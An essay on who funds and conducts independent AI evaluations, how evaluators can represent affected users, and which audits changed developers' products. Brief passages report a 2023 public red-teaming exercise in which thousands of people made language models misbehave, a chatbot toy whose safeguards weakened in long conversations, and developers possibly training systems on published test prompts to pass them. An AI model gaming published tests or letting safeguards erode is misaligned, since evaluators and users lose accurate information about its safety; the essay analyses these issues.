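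The amounts matter because they determine how much the institute depends on its industry funders. If Anthropic supplied $1 million of the $20 million, the institute could lose that money and cut a few projects, but if the three industry funders together supplied $12 million, losing them would end most of the work. Readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth, so publishing the amounts would be an easy and useful reform.

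The technology writer Gruber (2026) wished the institute luck but was skeptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* columnist who became the institute's first new employee, had said that funders "get no say over what we publish". He added that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Post* had never softened his criticism of Amazon. Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work, told Hendrix that companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. He said the group's ratings had angered companies for 20 years. He also said it would be "great if government did this", but that the current government was not inclined to.

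Fowler and Reed make a good case for the institute's editorial independence, but neither answers the worry about its financial independence. A funder with no say over this year's report can still decide not to pay for next year's. The comparison with the *Post* also shows that an owner or funder can respect every individual article and still influence what an organization chooses to do. Bezos may have left Fowler's columns alone, but in 2024 he stopped the newspaper from endorsing a presidential candidate.

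The institute's one formal rule about conflicts of interest, which Common Sense Media described at the launch, excludes current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organizations from the board of advisors. This keeps current OpenAI employees off the board, but the institute still needs to renew its grants.

### What a harsh rating proves

Common Sense Media has given harsh ratings to products from companies that fund the institute and from companies that do not:

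| Product | Does the maker or its foundation fund the institute? | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes | Moderate |
| ChatGPT-5 | Yes | High |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Google Gemini for schools | Not listed | High |
| Grok | Not listed | Unacceptable |

The rating of ChatGPT for Teens refutes the suspicion that the OpenAI Foundation bought a guaranteed pass, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's money had no effect. Bias is the difference between the rating a product got and the rating it would have got without the money, and nobody can observe the second one. Even a timid evaluator will fail a product that is bad enough, because passing it would destroy the evaluator's reputation. The money might matter only in closer cases, where an evaluator could reasonably choose either "moderate" or "high".

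The institute also has funders who compete with each other. A harsh rating of ChatGPT could help Anthropic, so it cannot show that the institute is free of influence from all its funders. Claude's milder rating may reflect special treatment, but it may also reflect Anthropic's ban on users under 18 or better performance by the product. Five ratings are far too few to separate these explanations statistically, especially when the products differ so much.

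Blind grading would provide better evidence. The institute could remove product names from a sample of transcripts and give them to outside clinicians who did not know which companies funded it. If the clinicians scored Claude's replies much more harshly than the institute had, that would be a reason to suspect bias. Some replies would reveal which chatbot wrote them, and blind grading could not detect bias in the choice of prompts, but it would test the grading itself, where judgment matters most.

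### The ballot measure

Common Sense Media has also worked with OpenAI politically. In late 2025, each was sponsoring its own California ballot initiative on children and AI. On January 9, 2026, they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The measure would restrict companion chatbots for minors, ban advertising aimed at children, and require companies to estimate users' ages and undergo independent child safety audits. The state attorney general would enforce the rules.

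The group described this as OpenAI supporting a measure Common Sense Media had written. That fairly describes who drafted it, but OpenAI also benefited, because it no longer had to fight a rival initiative and could present itself as an ally of a trusted children's group. In January, Common Sense Media left open whether it would seek the protections through the legislature or from voters in November. By May, Reed told Hendrix there was "a good chance this year" of passing strong chatbot rules in California.

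Reed also said that the institute would leave advocacy to its parent, Common Sense Media. The separation is worth having, but the institute still operates under Common Sense Media, whose leaders may need OpenAI's support for a bill while the institute is preparing to publish a bad rating of ChatGPT. The alliance did not prevent such a rating in October 2026. Still, it would be safer to give the institute its own board with the final say over publication, so that nobody negotiating over legislation could delay a rating.

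The parent also has an interest in the content of the law, because a requirement for independent child safety audits would create demand for the kind of work the institute does. This gives lawmakers a reason to get advice on the details from someone who does not expect to carry out the audits. It is not a reason to oppose the requirement, since the people who understand a problem are usually the ones who propose laws about it.

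### Evaluators that live on donations

Because METR refuses money from AI companies, it depends on a small number of large gifts. In 2024, it received about $17 million, enough for roughly two years at its 2025 budget, through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from wealthy donors for a few ambitious projects. A nonprofit funded this way can operate without having to please the companies it evaluates, as long as it convinces a handful of people that its work is worth continuing.

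Other nonprofits in the field have similarly narrow support. AVERI, a think tank that develops standards for auditing AI companies, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists eight funders, including the large philanthropy Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could profit if audits became common. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A nonprofit can therefore be funded by someone with a stake in a developer even if the developer itself pays nothing.

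Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators' ties to industry, objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that their own AEF-1 standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The objection is sound as far as disclosure goes, and it would be easy to ask major donors to declare such holdings. Refusing money from everyone who has invested in AI would be much harder, because many of the people who can afford to fund this work made their money in technology.

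University researchers have more secure salaries than most nonprofit staff, but they can also have financial ties to the industry. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88 percent of AI faculty and 97 percent of ethics faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies. These figures probably overstate how common dependence is, since they count a single old grant the same as a current salary. Still, they show how hard it would be to assemble a panel of experts with no such history.

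### Governments as funders

A government institute depends on the support of whoever is in power, though it does not need a developer's fees or a donor's approval. The purposes of the two best-known institutes have both changed. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department said the new center would concentrate on national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

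More than 200 organizations joined the earlier American institute's consortium to develop ways of evaluating AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024). Abdu and Jacobs note that under the new administration, US policy tied technical standards for AI to national security, free speech and "American values".

Political influence mainly affects what the institutes choose to test. An institute told to ignore bias will publish no findings of bias, even if its staff are honest. The changes described above do not mean that either institute reports false results. The British institute reported that OpenAI's models could break into its simulated network, even though this finding was inconvenient for a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

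The argument from payment also applies when a government evaluates a foreign product. In September 2025, the American center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well have been accurate, but the center's political superiors plainly preferred that result. Readers have reason to want a second evaluation from someone with nothing to gain either way.

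Evaluators can also depend on a legislature for their budgets. The American center belongs to NIST, the national standards agency. In fiscal year 2024, Congress earmarked so much of NIST's money for specific projects that funding for its core programs fell by almost $100 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*. The article proposes a separate foundation that could raise money for NIST's AI work. That would protect the work from Congress's budget decisions, but it would again matter who the donors were.

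### Pooling the money

A pooled fund collects money from many companies and pays evaluators from the total, so no company pays its own evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for such a fund, noting that many evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* sets out the most detailed plan. A law would require AI companies to pay into the fund on a sliding scale. One public body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose among them for each job. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages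 of the work, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

The plan also sets aside money to repeat evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the repeats. These would serve the same purpose as the surprise visits in Gujarat. Without them, an evaluator with a guaranteed income might do careless work and never get caught.

The paper draws on several existing institutions, including the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies and from brokers. The PCAOB is a good model for raising money but a poor one for paying evaluators, because the fees fund the inspectors while each company still hires and pays its own auditor. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission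 supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is closer to what AI evaluation needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly, and separate committees choose the research and review the results without the sponsors' involvement. Its best-known work, published in 2000, was a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis, paid for partly with industry money, largely confirmed them and so supported stricter pollution rules.

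Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, shows the limits of a voluntary fund. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the trustees must agree before anyone can remove a board member. This protects the board from sudden retaliation. But the trust will eventually run out unless Meta adds more, so the board's long-term survival still depends on the company it judges.

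The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded by fees from companies that opt in. An opt-in scheme would be easier to pass, but companies could still threaten to withdraw. Suppose ten companies each pay $10 million a year. If one leaves after a damaging report, the body loses 10 percent of its income and may lose the right to assign that company an auditor. The other nine will have seen that they can leave too. A compulsory fee avoids this unless the companies persuade lawmakers to repeal it.

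Pooling also moves power to whoever runs the fund. The federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The PCAOB had secure fees, but the SEC, which oversees it, still dismissed its chairman in 2021, a few months after a new president took office. A fund for AI evaluation would need fixed terms for its leaders as well as a reliable income, and even those might not be enough.

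The people making the proposals have a stake in them too. *Key Institutional Considerations* has four authors, all with ties to organizations that evaluate AI, and such organizations would receive money from the fund. The paper recommends that applicants have no vote on how the fund awards money, which is the right precaution.

A pooled fund might change little for advocacy groups. It would pay qualified evaluators to carry out assigned tests, but much of the value of a group like Common Sense Media comes from testing products that nobody asked it to test. However, the plan includes open grants for new methods and new evaluators, and lawmakers could add a small share for unsolicited tests. An advocacy group that took the money would have to satisfy the fund's administrator, so it would be wise to keep other donors too.

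### When everyone knows everyone

No funding scheme would remove the personal and intellectual closeness between evaluators and companies. Advanced AI safety is a small field and could become a monoculture, in which evaluators and company staff have trained together, worked at the same organizations and come to worry about the same risks. For example, AVERI's leader, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI. That background helps him know what an auditor should ask to see, but it may also make some questions seem more natural than others.

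Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does too little about such ties. Its check on evaluators' employment leaves out recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules on family, friends and colleagues are too soft. The omission of pending offers is the most serious gap and the easiest to close. If an evaluator earning $200,000 is considering an $800,000 job at the company under review, paying the $200,000 from a pooled fund will not make the evaluation independent. The evaluator's employer could require staff to report talks about a job at once, and could then take those staff off the assignment.

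Shared assumptions among evaluators are harder to regulate than job offers. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns of "industry and ideological capture", and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. If everyone who evaluates AI worries mainly about models escaping human control, the field could produce excellent, unbiased work on that danger and nothing on whether a benefits office's chatbot gives disabled applicants wrong answers. The remedy is to fund evaluators from other professions, such as nurses, teachers and welfare lawyers, who would ask different questions.

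## Speaking for the people affected

Nurses, teachers and welfare lawyers see how AI systems affect other people, but they are seldom the ones who lose a benefit or get a dangerous answer. Many advocacy groups offer expertise and also say they speak for children, workers or disabled people. In 2000, *The Economist* challenged the charities and protest groups then campaigning on world trade by asking, "Who elected Oxfam?" An AI evaluator that speaks for users faces the same question, and the answer depends on what the evaluator means by representing them.

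### Four ways to represent users

Suppose a group tests the app that assigns work to delivery riders. The riders might have elected the group's leaders, and they might be able to demand explanations from those leaders or remove them. The testers might be riders themselves, or researchers who know the job well after a year of interviewing riders. A group could have any one of these qualities without the others. For example, a union official who last worked as a rider in 2015 can be elected and answerable to riders but know little about the current app, while a researcher may know the app thoroughly even though no rider chose her.

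The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes an influential classification from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book, which distinguishes four kinds of representation. Formalistic representation covers both being chosen and being answerable. Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them, and substantive representation means acting in their interests. Pitkin does not list knowing people's situation, but it is hard to act in their interests without that knowledge.

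Pitkin objected that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability. If a company picks ten riders for a panel, they may resemble the other riders, but the other riders cannot remove them. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge thinks resemblance is useful in some circumstances, such as when a group distrusts outsiders or has not yet worked out what its interests are. Many users of AI products are probably in that position, since they may sense that a chatbot treats them badly before anyone has named the problem.

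Mansbridge also points out that accountability can mean giving an account as well as facing penalties. Users can rarely penalize an advocacy group, but any group can explain why it tested for one harm and not another, and let users question the explanation.

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience, not as a fact that an election settles. For example, a charity's press office might tell lawmakers that the charity stands for "vulnerable teenagers". Many of those teenagers may not think of themselves as vulnerable. They can reject the description, which Saward calls "reading back", but only if they hear about it and someone listens. Otherwise the claim may silence the people it describes. Saward's *Making Representations* argues that such claims gain some democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts them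 under certain conditions. A charity could start by asking a few hundred teenagers whether the description fits them.

A group can also end up representing people without meaning to. In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin (2021) argues that audiences make someone an informal representative by treating them as one. If senators ask a testing nonprofit what parents want and rely on the answer, the nonprofit represents parents to those senators, even if it publicly denies that role. Salkin holds that people who speak for marginalized groups have duties both to treat those groups democratically and to advance their cause. If these duties conflict, the democratic ones take priority unless there is a special justification.

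### Who elected Oxfam?

Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, distinguishes the people a self-appointed representative claims to speak for from the people who can authorize it and hold it to account. The musician Bono claimed to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but he sought authorization from the more than seven million members of his organization, ONE. Montanaro accepts that such a representative may do good, though not in a recognizably democratic way. AI evaluators, too, often answer to people other than those they claim to speak for. A child safety group, for example, speaks for children but has to satisfy the foundations that renew its grants. Montanaro would still hold the group to a representative's duties, because its sense of obligation might otherwise shift toward its donors.

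Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, thinks international charities should be judged by whether they misuse their power, not by how well they represent people. Most of them deny representing anyone, so accusing them of doing it badly achieves little. They also do many things that are not representation, such as publishing facts.

Rubenstein's main example is a section of a 2010 US law that required companies to show that their minerals did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo, or at least had not contributed to the conflict there. Two Western campaign groups, Enough and Global Witness, helped write it. Academics and activists in both countries warned that mining companies would leave and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs. She thinks this largely happened, though Enough disagreed. The two groups could reply that they never claimed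 to speak for the miners, but they still helped crowd out Congolese organizations that could have done so better.

Rubenstein describes four misuses of power, and each has a fairly close equivalent in AI testing:

- An evaluator could damage people's basic interests, for instance if a harsh rating led a school to withdraw a chatbot that a blind student relied on.
- It could displace better representatives by taking the only seat at a hearing that a teenagers' group might have filled.
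- It could build up so much influence over lawmakers that smaller groups were afraid to criticize it.
- It could exploit a poorer partner's lack of alternatives, perhaps by offering community testers a small fee and no say in the report.

She judges Oxfam more favorably. In 2011, Oxfam and three Ghanaian organizations published a report challenging the official figures on health insurance in Ghana. The insurance authority had implied that 62 percent of the population was covered, and the report argued that the true figure could be as low as 18 percent. The authority accused Oxfam of trying to "tarnish" an African initiative, but later changed its method and arrived at a much lower estimate. The public got a better figure even though no Ghanaian had elected Oxfam. However, the Ghanaian partners lost some of the credit because the authority and the World Bank kept calling it "the Oxfam report".

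Rubenstein's test suits evaluators that only publish findings, since they can hurt people without claiming to represent anyone. Montanaro's test is more useful once a group lobbies or raises money in children's name, because the group is then claiming to represent them and should be able to defend that claim.

### Standing and evidence

People often conflate two arguments for involving those whom a system affects. The moral argument is that people who bear the consequences should help decide which harms to test for. The practical argument is that they notice failures experts miss. Riders could deserve a say in a test's priorities even if they never found a fault that engineers had missed. A company could also pay riders to find faults, and fix every fault they reported, without letting them help set those priorities.

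To show that affected people had real standing, an evaluator would need records of who set the agenda and whether the affected people could change it. The best evidence would be a case where the evaluator gave up one of its own priorities because users preferred another. Holding a workshop is much weaker evidence. *Who Audits the Auditors?* quotes an audit lead at a social media company who described design sessions with "lots of sticky notes" but had never seen anything from them reach the model, the code or the data.

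The practical argument needs a comparison between affected people and professional testers. Researchers could give both groups the same product, hours and pay, and have judges confirm each failure without knowing who found it. Suppose riders found 40 real failures and engineers found 50, with 25 in common. Each group would have found failures the other missed (15 for the riders and 25 for the engineers), which would be a good reason to use both.

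Such a result is to be expected, because a test of typical questions can easily miss a small group. Suppose one in every 2,000 questions to a benefits office's chatbot comes from a deaf claimant who cannot do a telephone interview. An expert who tests 1,000 typical questions has only about a 39 percent chance of including one like it, while a deaf claimant would probably ask it first. Professional auditors can also leave small groups out deliberately. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that the chief science officer of Pymetrics, when asked about transgender and intersex people, cited small samples and clients' lack of any legal duty to check.

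### What users have found

In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping tool seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Twitter replied that its tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias. A later company study found that the tool modestly favored white faces, and in 2021 Twitter published the code and offered prizes for finding other harms. Entrants showed that the tool favored young, slim faces and English text over Arabic, and tended to crop out elderly and disabled people. Ordinary users noticed the first problem, but a graduate student in computer science won the contest, so the contest is better evidence for opening systems to outsiders than for the value of personal experience.

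*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) explains such discoveries by noting that some failures arise only in particular contexts, or when people use a product in ways that a controlled audit did not anticipate. In a 2022 experiment that allows a closer comparison with expert work, Michelle Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit a widely used program that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person rated a small set of comments, and software used those ratings to predict where that person would disagree with the program on many others. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention. For example, the program missed veiled hatred and penalized slurs that marginalized groups had reclaimed.

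Disabled people have found failures that a search for offensive language would probably miss. In 2023, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability. Participants rarely called its answers blatantly offensive but objected to subtler stereotypes, such as those in stories where disabled people existed to inspire others or waited for an able-bodied person to save them.

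*WeAudit* (2025) cites several studies in which users found biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. It also presents a system that guides users as they explore a generator, report what they find, discuss it and verify one another's reports. Verification matters because a user's first impression, like an expert's, can be wrong.

Public red-teaming involves far more people. At a hackers' conference in Las Vegas in 2023, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run an exercise in which 2,244 participants tried to make eight language models misbehave. Judges accepted 2,702 of their 17,469 conversations, about 15 percent, as successful. The event showed that thousands of people can test models in a few days, but not that they found problems the companies didn't know about. Visitors to a hackers' conference are also not typical of the people AI harms. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence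 and Singapore's government brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, who tested four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. These participants were closer to the communities concerned, but they were still mostly experts.

Workers can obtain evidence that no test account could produce. Worker Info Exchange, a British nonprofit, helps drivers use data protection law to get records of their own work from companies like Uber. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford worked with it to analyze 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than half. The researchers could measure this change only by pooling the records of many drivers. The drivers volunteered and may have been unusually dissatisfied, though that would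 not easily explain a change over time in their own records.

This is good evidence that affected people find different failures, but it does not show how many there are or how serious they are. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) reports that studies of user-led audits have mostly been small and researchers have struggled to combine and interpret the feedback. It proposes collecting individual reports and looking for patterns. One patient who reports that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine may have misread the answer, but 40 similar reports about the same medicine would justify a proper test. The reports would not give a failure rate, because nobody would know how many patients were told the right dose and reported nothing.

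*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study that designed audit tools with educators in Hawai‘i, warns that the usual practice of hiring users for audits through crowdwork websites may not produce the best results. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* notes that no fixed group of auditors can cover everything people might type into a generative system, and that users find it a burden to invent harmful content. That burden could be heaviest for the people with the most relevant experience, such as abuse survivors. Reviewing replies to prompts written by someone else would spare them some of it.

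*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that when a chatbot adapts to each user, simulated tests can miss harms that develop through a person's own use of it. A tester with a new account would not see what the chatbot says to someone who has confided in it for a year, so that person may have to help with the audit.

Professional auditors have been slow to involve the people affected. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), 19 of the 46 auditors who answered the question (41 percent) called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two (4 percent) linked to documents showing that they had done so. The share who had involved them was probably higher, because only seven auditors linked to any documentation of their methods, and some cited confidentiality agreements with clients. The survey also did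 not systematically cover audits that communities run themselves. Still, 15 of 43 auditors reported lacking the access they needed to people who had dealt with the system in real life.

### Children, divided groups and bystanders

Children cannot authorize a representative the way adults can. Their parents usually act for them, but parents and children may want different things from a chatbot. Many parents would welcome an alert whenever a teenager mentions self-harm, but a teenager whose father is violent might be in more danger if the alert went to him. A group that consulted only parents could easily assume that more alerts are always better.

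The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child offers a sensible compromise, which is to hear children's views and weigh them according to age and maturity. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) observes that user-led auditing often neglects young people, although they can do it well. In 2025, Luis Morales-Navarro and colleagues described a two-week workshop in which 14 teenagers, aged 14 and 15, audited the AI model behind a TikTok tool for making video filters. Among other things, the teenagers chose to look at age bias, which professional audits seldom examine. The researchers checked the work and came to similar conclusions. A child safety group could involve teenagers in this way and publish their priorities separately from their parents', so that claims about what families want don't hide disagreements between the two.

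Adults in the same group disagree as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Iris Marion Young's example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Some disabled people may want image generators to show wheelchairs so that disability is visible, while others may be tired of seeing disability shown only that way. Rubenstein advises advocates who cannot settle such a disagreement to turn to groups that share more of their vision. This advice is reasonable for a campaign but dangerous for an evaluator, which could end up consulting only people who agree with it.

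Evaluators do better to report how opinions differ within a group. Suppose 100 disabled testers read a chatbot's advice on finding work, and 40 object to it. If 35 of those 40 have a mental illness, the useful finding is that the chatbot gives poor advice to people with mental illnesses, not that 60 percent of disabled people are satisfied.

Bystanders are harder to reach because they never used the product. A landlord's screening software may reject a tenant, or a girl's classmates may use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of her. User-led audits leave both out by design. The tenant may not know the software exists. A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said algorithms do the most harm where they are "the least visible", and respondents ranked notifying people about automated decisions second among 13 possible priorities for regulation. Without such notice,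 evaluators can look for bystanders through tenants' unions, legal aid offices and services for victims. They should also give more weight to people with more at stake, since a million satisfied users of an image generator do not cancel out the harm to a few hundred girls.

Some campaigns also need alarming results to raise money. Rubenstein cites the argument that Enough and Global Witness had economic and institutional reasons to keep promoting the idea that minerals drove the war in Congo. Global Witness had also published a survey of seven mining communities, so doing research is not enough to guard against this incentive. It can mislead people even when nobody lies. If a group runs ten tests that each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one. If it publishes only the alarming results, its supporters may read about one failure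 and never learn that the system passed the other nine tests.

### Whether advocates are too biased to test

Critics usually object that advocacy groups have already decided the product is harmful. That belief could affect which prompts the groups write, how they grade unclear replies and what they publish, so critics may conclude that nobody should rely on the groups' tests.

The objection is sound for grading and publication but much weaker for the choice of subject. A charity for people with eating disorders can legitimately limit its tests to what a chatbot says about food and weight, provided it describes them that way, but it can't legitimately grade a harmless answer as dangerous because it dislikes the company. Several safeguards can help keep a group's commitments from influencing its results.

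A group can register its test plan before sending any prompts. It gives an outside body a dated copy of the prompts, the grading rules, the number of repetitions and the threshold for failure, and commits to publishing whatever it finds. Some evidence from psychology suggests that this matters. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary papers with "registered reports", which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Researchers may have used registered reports for more doubtful hypotheses, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Testers can still follow up surprises, which are often what affected users contribute, by reporting them as leads and then registering a second test to confirm them.

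Publishing the prompts lets critics see whether the group chose unfair ones, but it also lets the developer train its chatbot to pass them. The group could publish a random half and keep the other half private for the next round. If the chatbot then improved only on the published prompts, the developer would probably have trained it on those prompts without fixing the underlying problem.

Adversarial review means inviting an opponent to criticize the plan before the work begins. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a more ambitious version, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what each result would mean. An evaluator could give the developer two weeks to object to the test method, but no power to delay the test or change the findings. Such a review might have prevented much of the argument over ChatGPT's parental alerts, because OpenAI could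 have mentioned the activation delay at the start.

Other evaluators also have commitments, and not only to their funders. Academics, for example, benefit from surprising results. Advocates are at least open about what they want, though their interests can also be mixed, as Common Sense Media's were when it joined OpenAI in backing a ballot measure. Other evaluators' biases do not excuse a badly designed test, and there is no reason to expect everyone's biases to cancel out. Everyone who tests AI should therefore use the same safeguards.

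Knowing an evaluator's bias can also help readers interpret its results. If a children's group that has campaigned against a chatbot then passes it in a properly registered test, parents have better reason to believe that result than a pass from the chatbot's maker.

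## Audits that changed what developers did

A developer can leave its product unchanged even when a group registers its test plan, publishes its prompts and grades every reply fairly. When a developer does change something, the group that tested the product usually takes the credit. Regulators and journalists may claim it too, and the company may say it had already planned the change.

### When an audit deserves the credit

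An audit influences a developer if it leads the developer to do something it would otherwise not have done, or would have done later. News coverage and meetings with executives can lead to a change, but they don't count as one. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the audit, so a claim of influence has to rest on indirect evidence. It is reasonable to credit an audit in full if it meets four conditions:

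1. The developer made the change after learning of the finding.
2. The company, or a document such as a legal settlement, connects the change to the finding.
3. Someone tested the product again and confirmed the change.
4. Press reports, regulators, lawsuits and the company's existing plans do not explain the change equally well.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a report changed what a developer did. If a company announces safety changes to its chatbot twice a year on average, at random times, an announcement would follow about 15 percent of critical reports within a month, even if nobody at the company read them. A group that published 20 reports could expect this to happen about three times by chance.

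A company's own account of why it made a change is useful evidence, but it can understate or overstate a critic's influence. A company that expects a lawsuit has reason not to admit that a critic found a fault, while one that wants to look responsive may thank a critic for a change it had already scheduled.

Press coverage is only sometimes a separate cause of a company's changes. If a newspaper reports a nonprofit's results and the company acts out of embarrassment, the nonprofit still started the process. But if the reporters ran their own tests, they and the nonprofit should share the credit.

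A change can meet the standard and still be minor. OpenAI added a warning about delayed parental alerts to its help center after reading the Youth AI Safety Institute's draft. The link between the draft and the change is unusually clear, but the product itself worked as before.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-measured case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

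Buolamwini was a graduate researcher at MIT and had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that campaigns against bias in AI. When the paper came out, Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the audited companies, in its research division. For the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini worked with Deborah Raji, then a student at the University of Toronto. They retested the three companies in August 2018, using the same photographs, and added Amazon and Kairos.

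| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft publicly addressed the problem. IBM released its new version only about two months after receiving the results, so its engineers had probably started some of the work earlier.

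The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is only suggestive, because nobody tested those two in 2017, and they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. For Amazon, that is hard to believe. The smallest improvement among the named companies was 17.7 percentage points. To match it, Amazon's product would have had to start with an error rate of about 49 percent on darker-skinned women, which is no better than random guessing. Kairos would have had to start at about 40 percent, which is less far-fetched.

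Amazon, which had lagged behind before an audit named it, improved afterward. It disputed the follow-up's methods, but *Saving Face* (2020) reports that it then released an updated product, as Microsoft had done. In a new test on photographs of celebrities, both companies had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the only task on which researchers had publicly audited them.

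*Saving Face* also uses these data to warn that companies may have an incentive to repair only the tasks that auditors test in public, and may "overfit" their improvements to those tasks. The results on celebrity photographs suggest that the companies did more than memorize the parliamentary pictures, but a company that fixes its gender classifier may leave its age estimates as biased as before. An auditor who publicly tests one task therefore has some responsibility to choose one that matters. Microsoft later decided that guessing a person's gender was not worth offering, and announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature.

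The audit's wider influence is harder to measure. In June 2020, IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. The research had given campaigners much of their evidence, but the companies acted within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, during mass protests against the police. It is fair to call the audit a contributor to their decisions, but not the cause.

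Twitter's biased photo-cropping tool is a simpler case, because the company stopped using it for most image previews. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter did so after outside researchers and its own staff had confirmed the bias that users noticed. Anyone with an account could confirm the change by posting a tall photograph. Users' complaints had prompted Twitter's internal study, so the study was not really a separate cause.

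### The talking bear

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, part of a federation of American consumer groups, published tests of toys that talk with children. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy of Singapore that ran on an OpenAI model. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

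FoloToy and OpenAI both acted within days. FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety review. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, which cut off the company's access to the model behind the bear. PIRG's influence is especially clear in this case because both companies were responding to its published findings, and no regulator is known to have acted before they did. The press coverage was also based on PIRG's results.

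FoloToy ended the suspension before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of testing and stronger safeguards. Reporters found newer OpenAI models among the options on its website. A week is long enough to add a filter, but it leaves little time to find failures that appear only after a child has been chatting for half an hour. FoloToy's claim that it fixed the bear is no substitute for a retest, so PIRG deserves credit for the suspension but not yet for making the toy safer.

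The case also shows the advantage of going to a supplier. A consumer group has little power over a small foreign toymaker, which can ignore American press coverage. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and could cut off the toymaker on its own. But a supplier can quietly withdraw or restore access, and OpenAI acted only after outsiders tested the bear.

### Grok and the order of events

Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, offered image editing to all users in December 2025. Many asked it to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. X restricted the tool twice in January 2026, while researchers, regulators and governments were all putting pressure on the company:

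| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its first analysis; Ofcom, the British regulator, contacts X |
| 7 | Bloomberg publishes a researcher's count of the images |
| 9 | X limits image generation to paying users |
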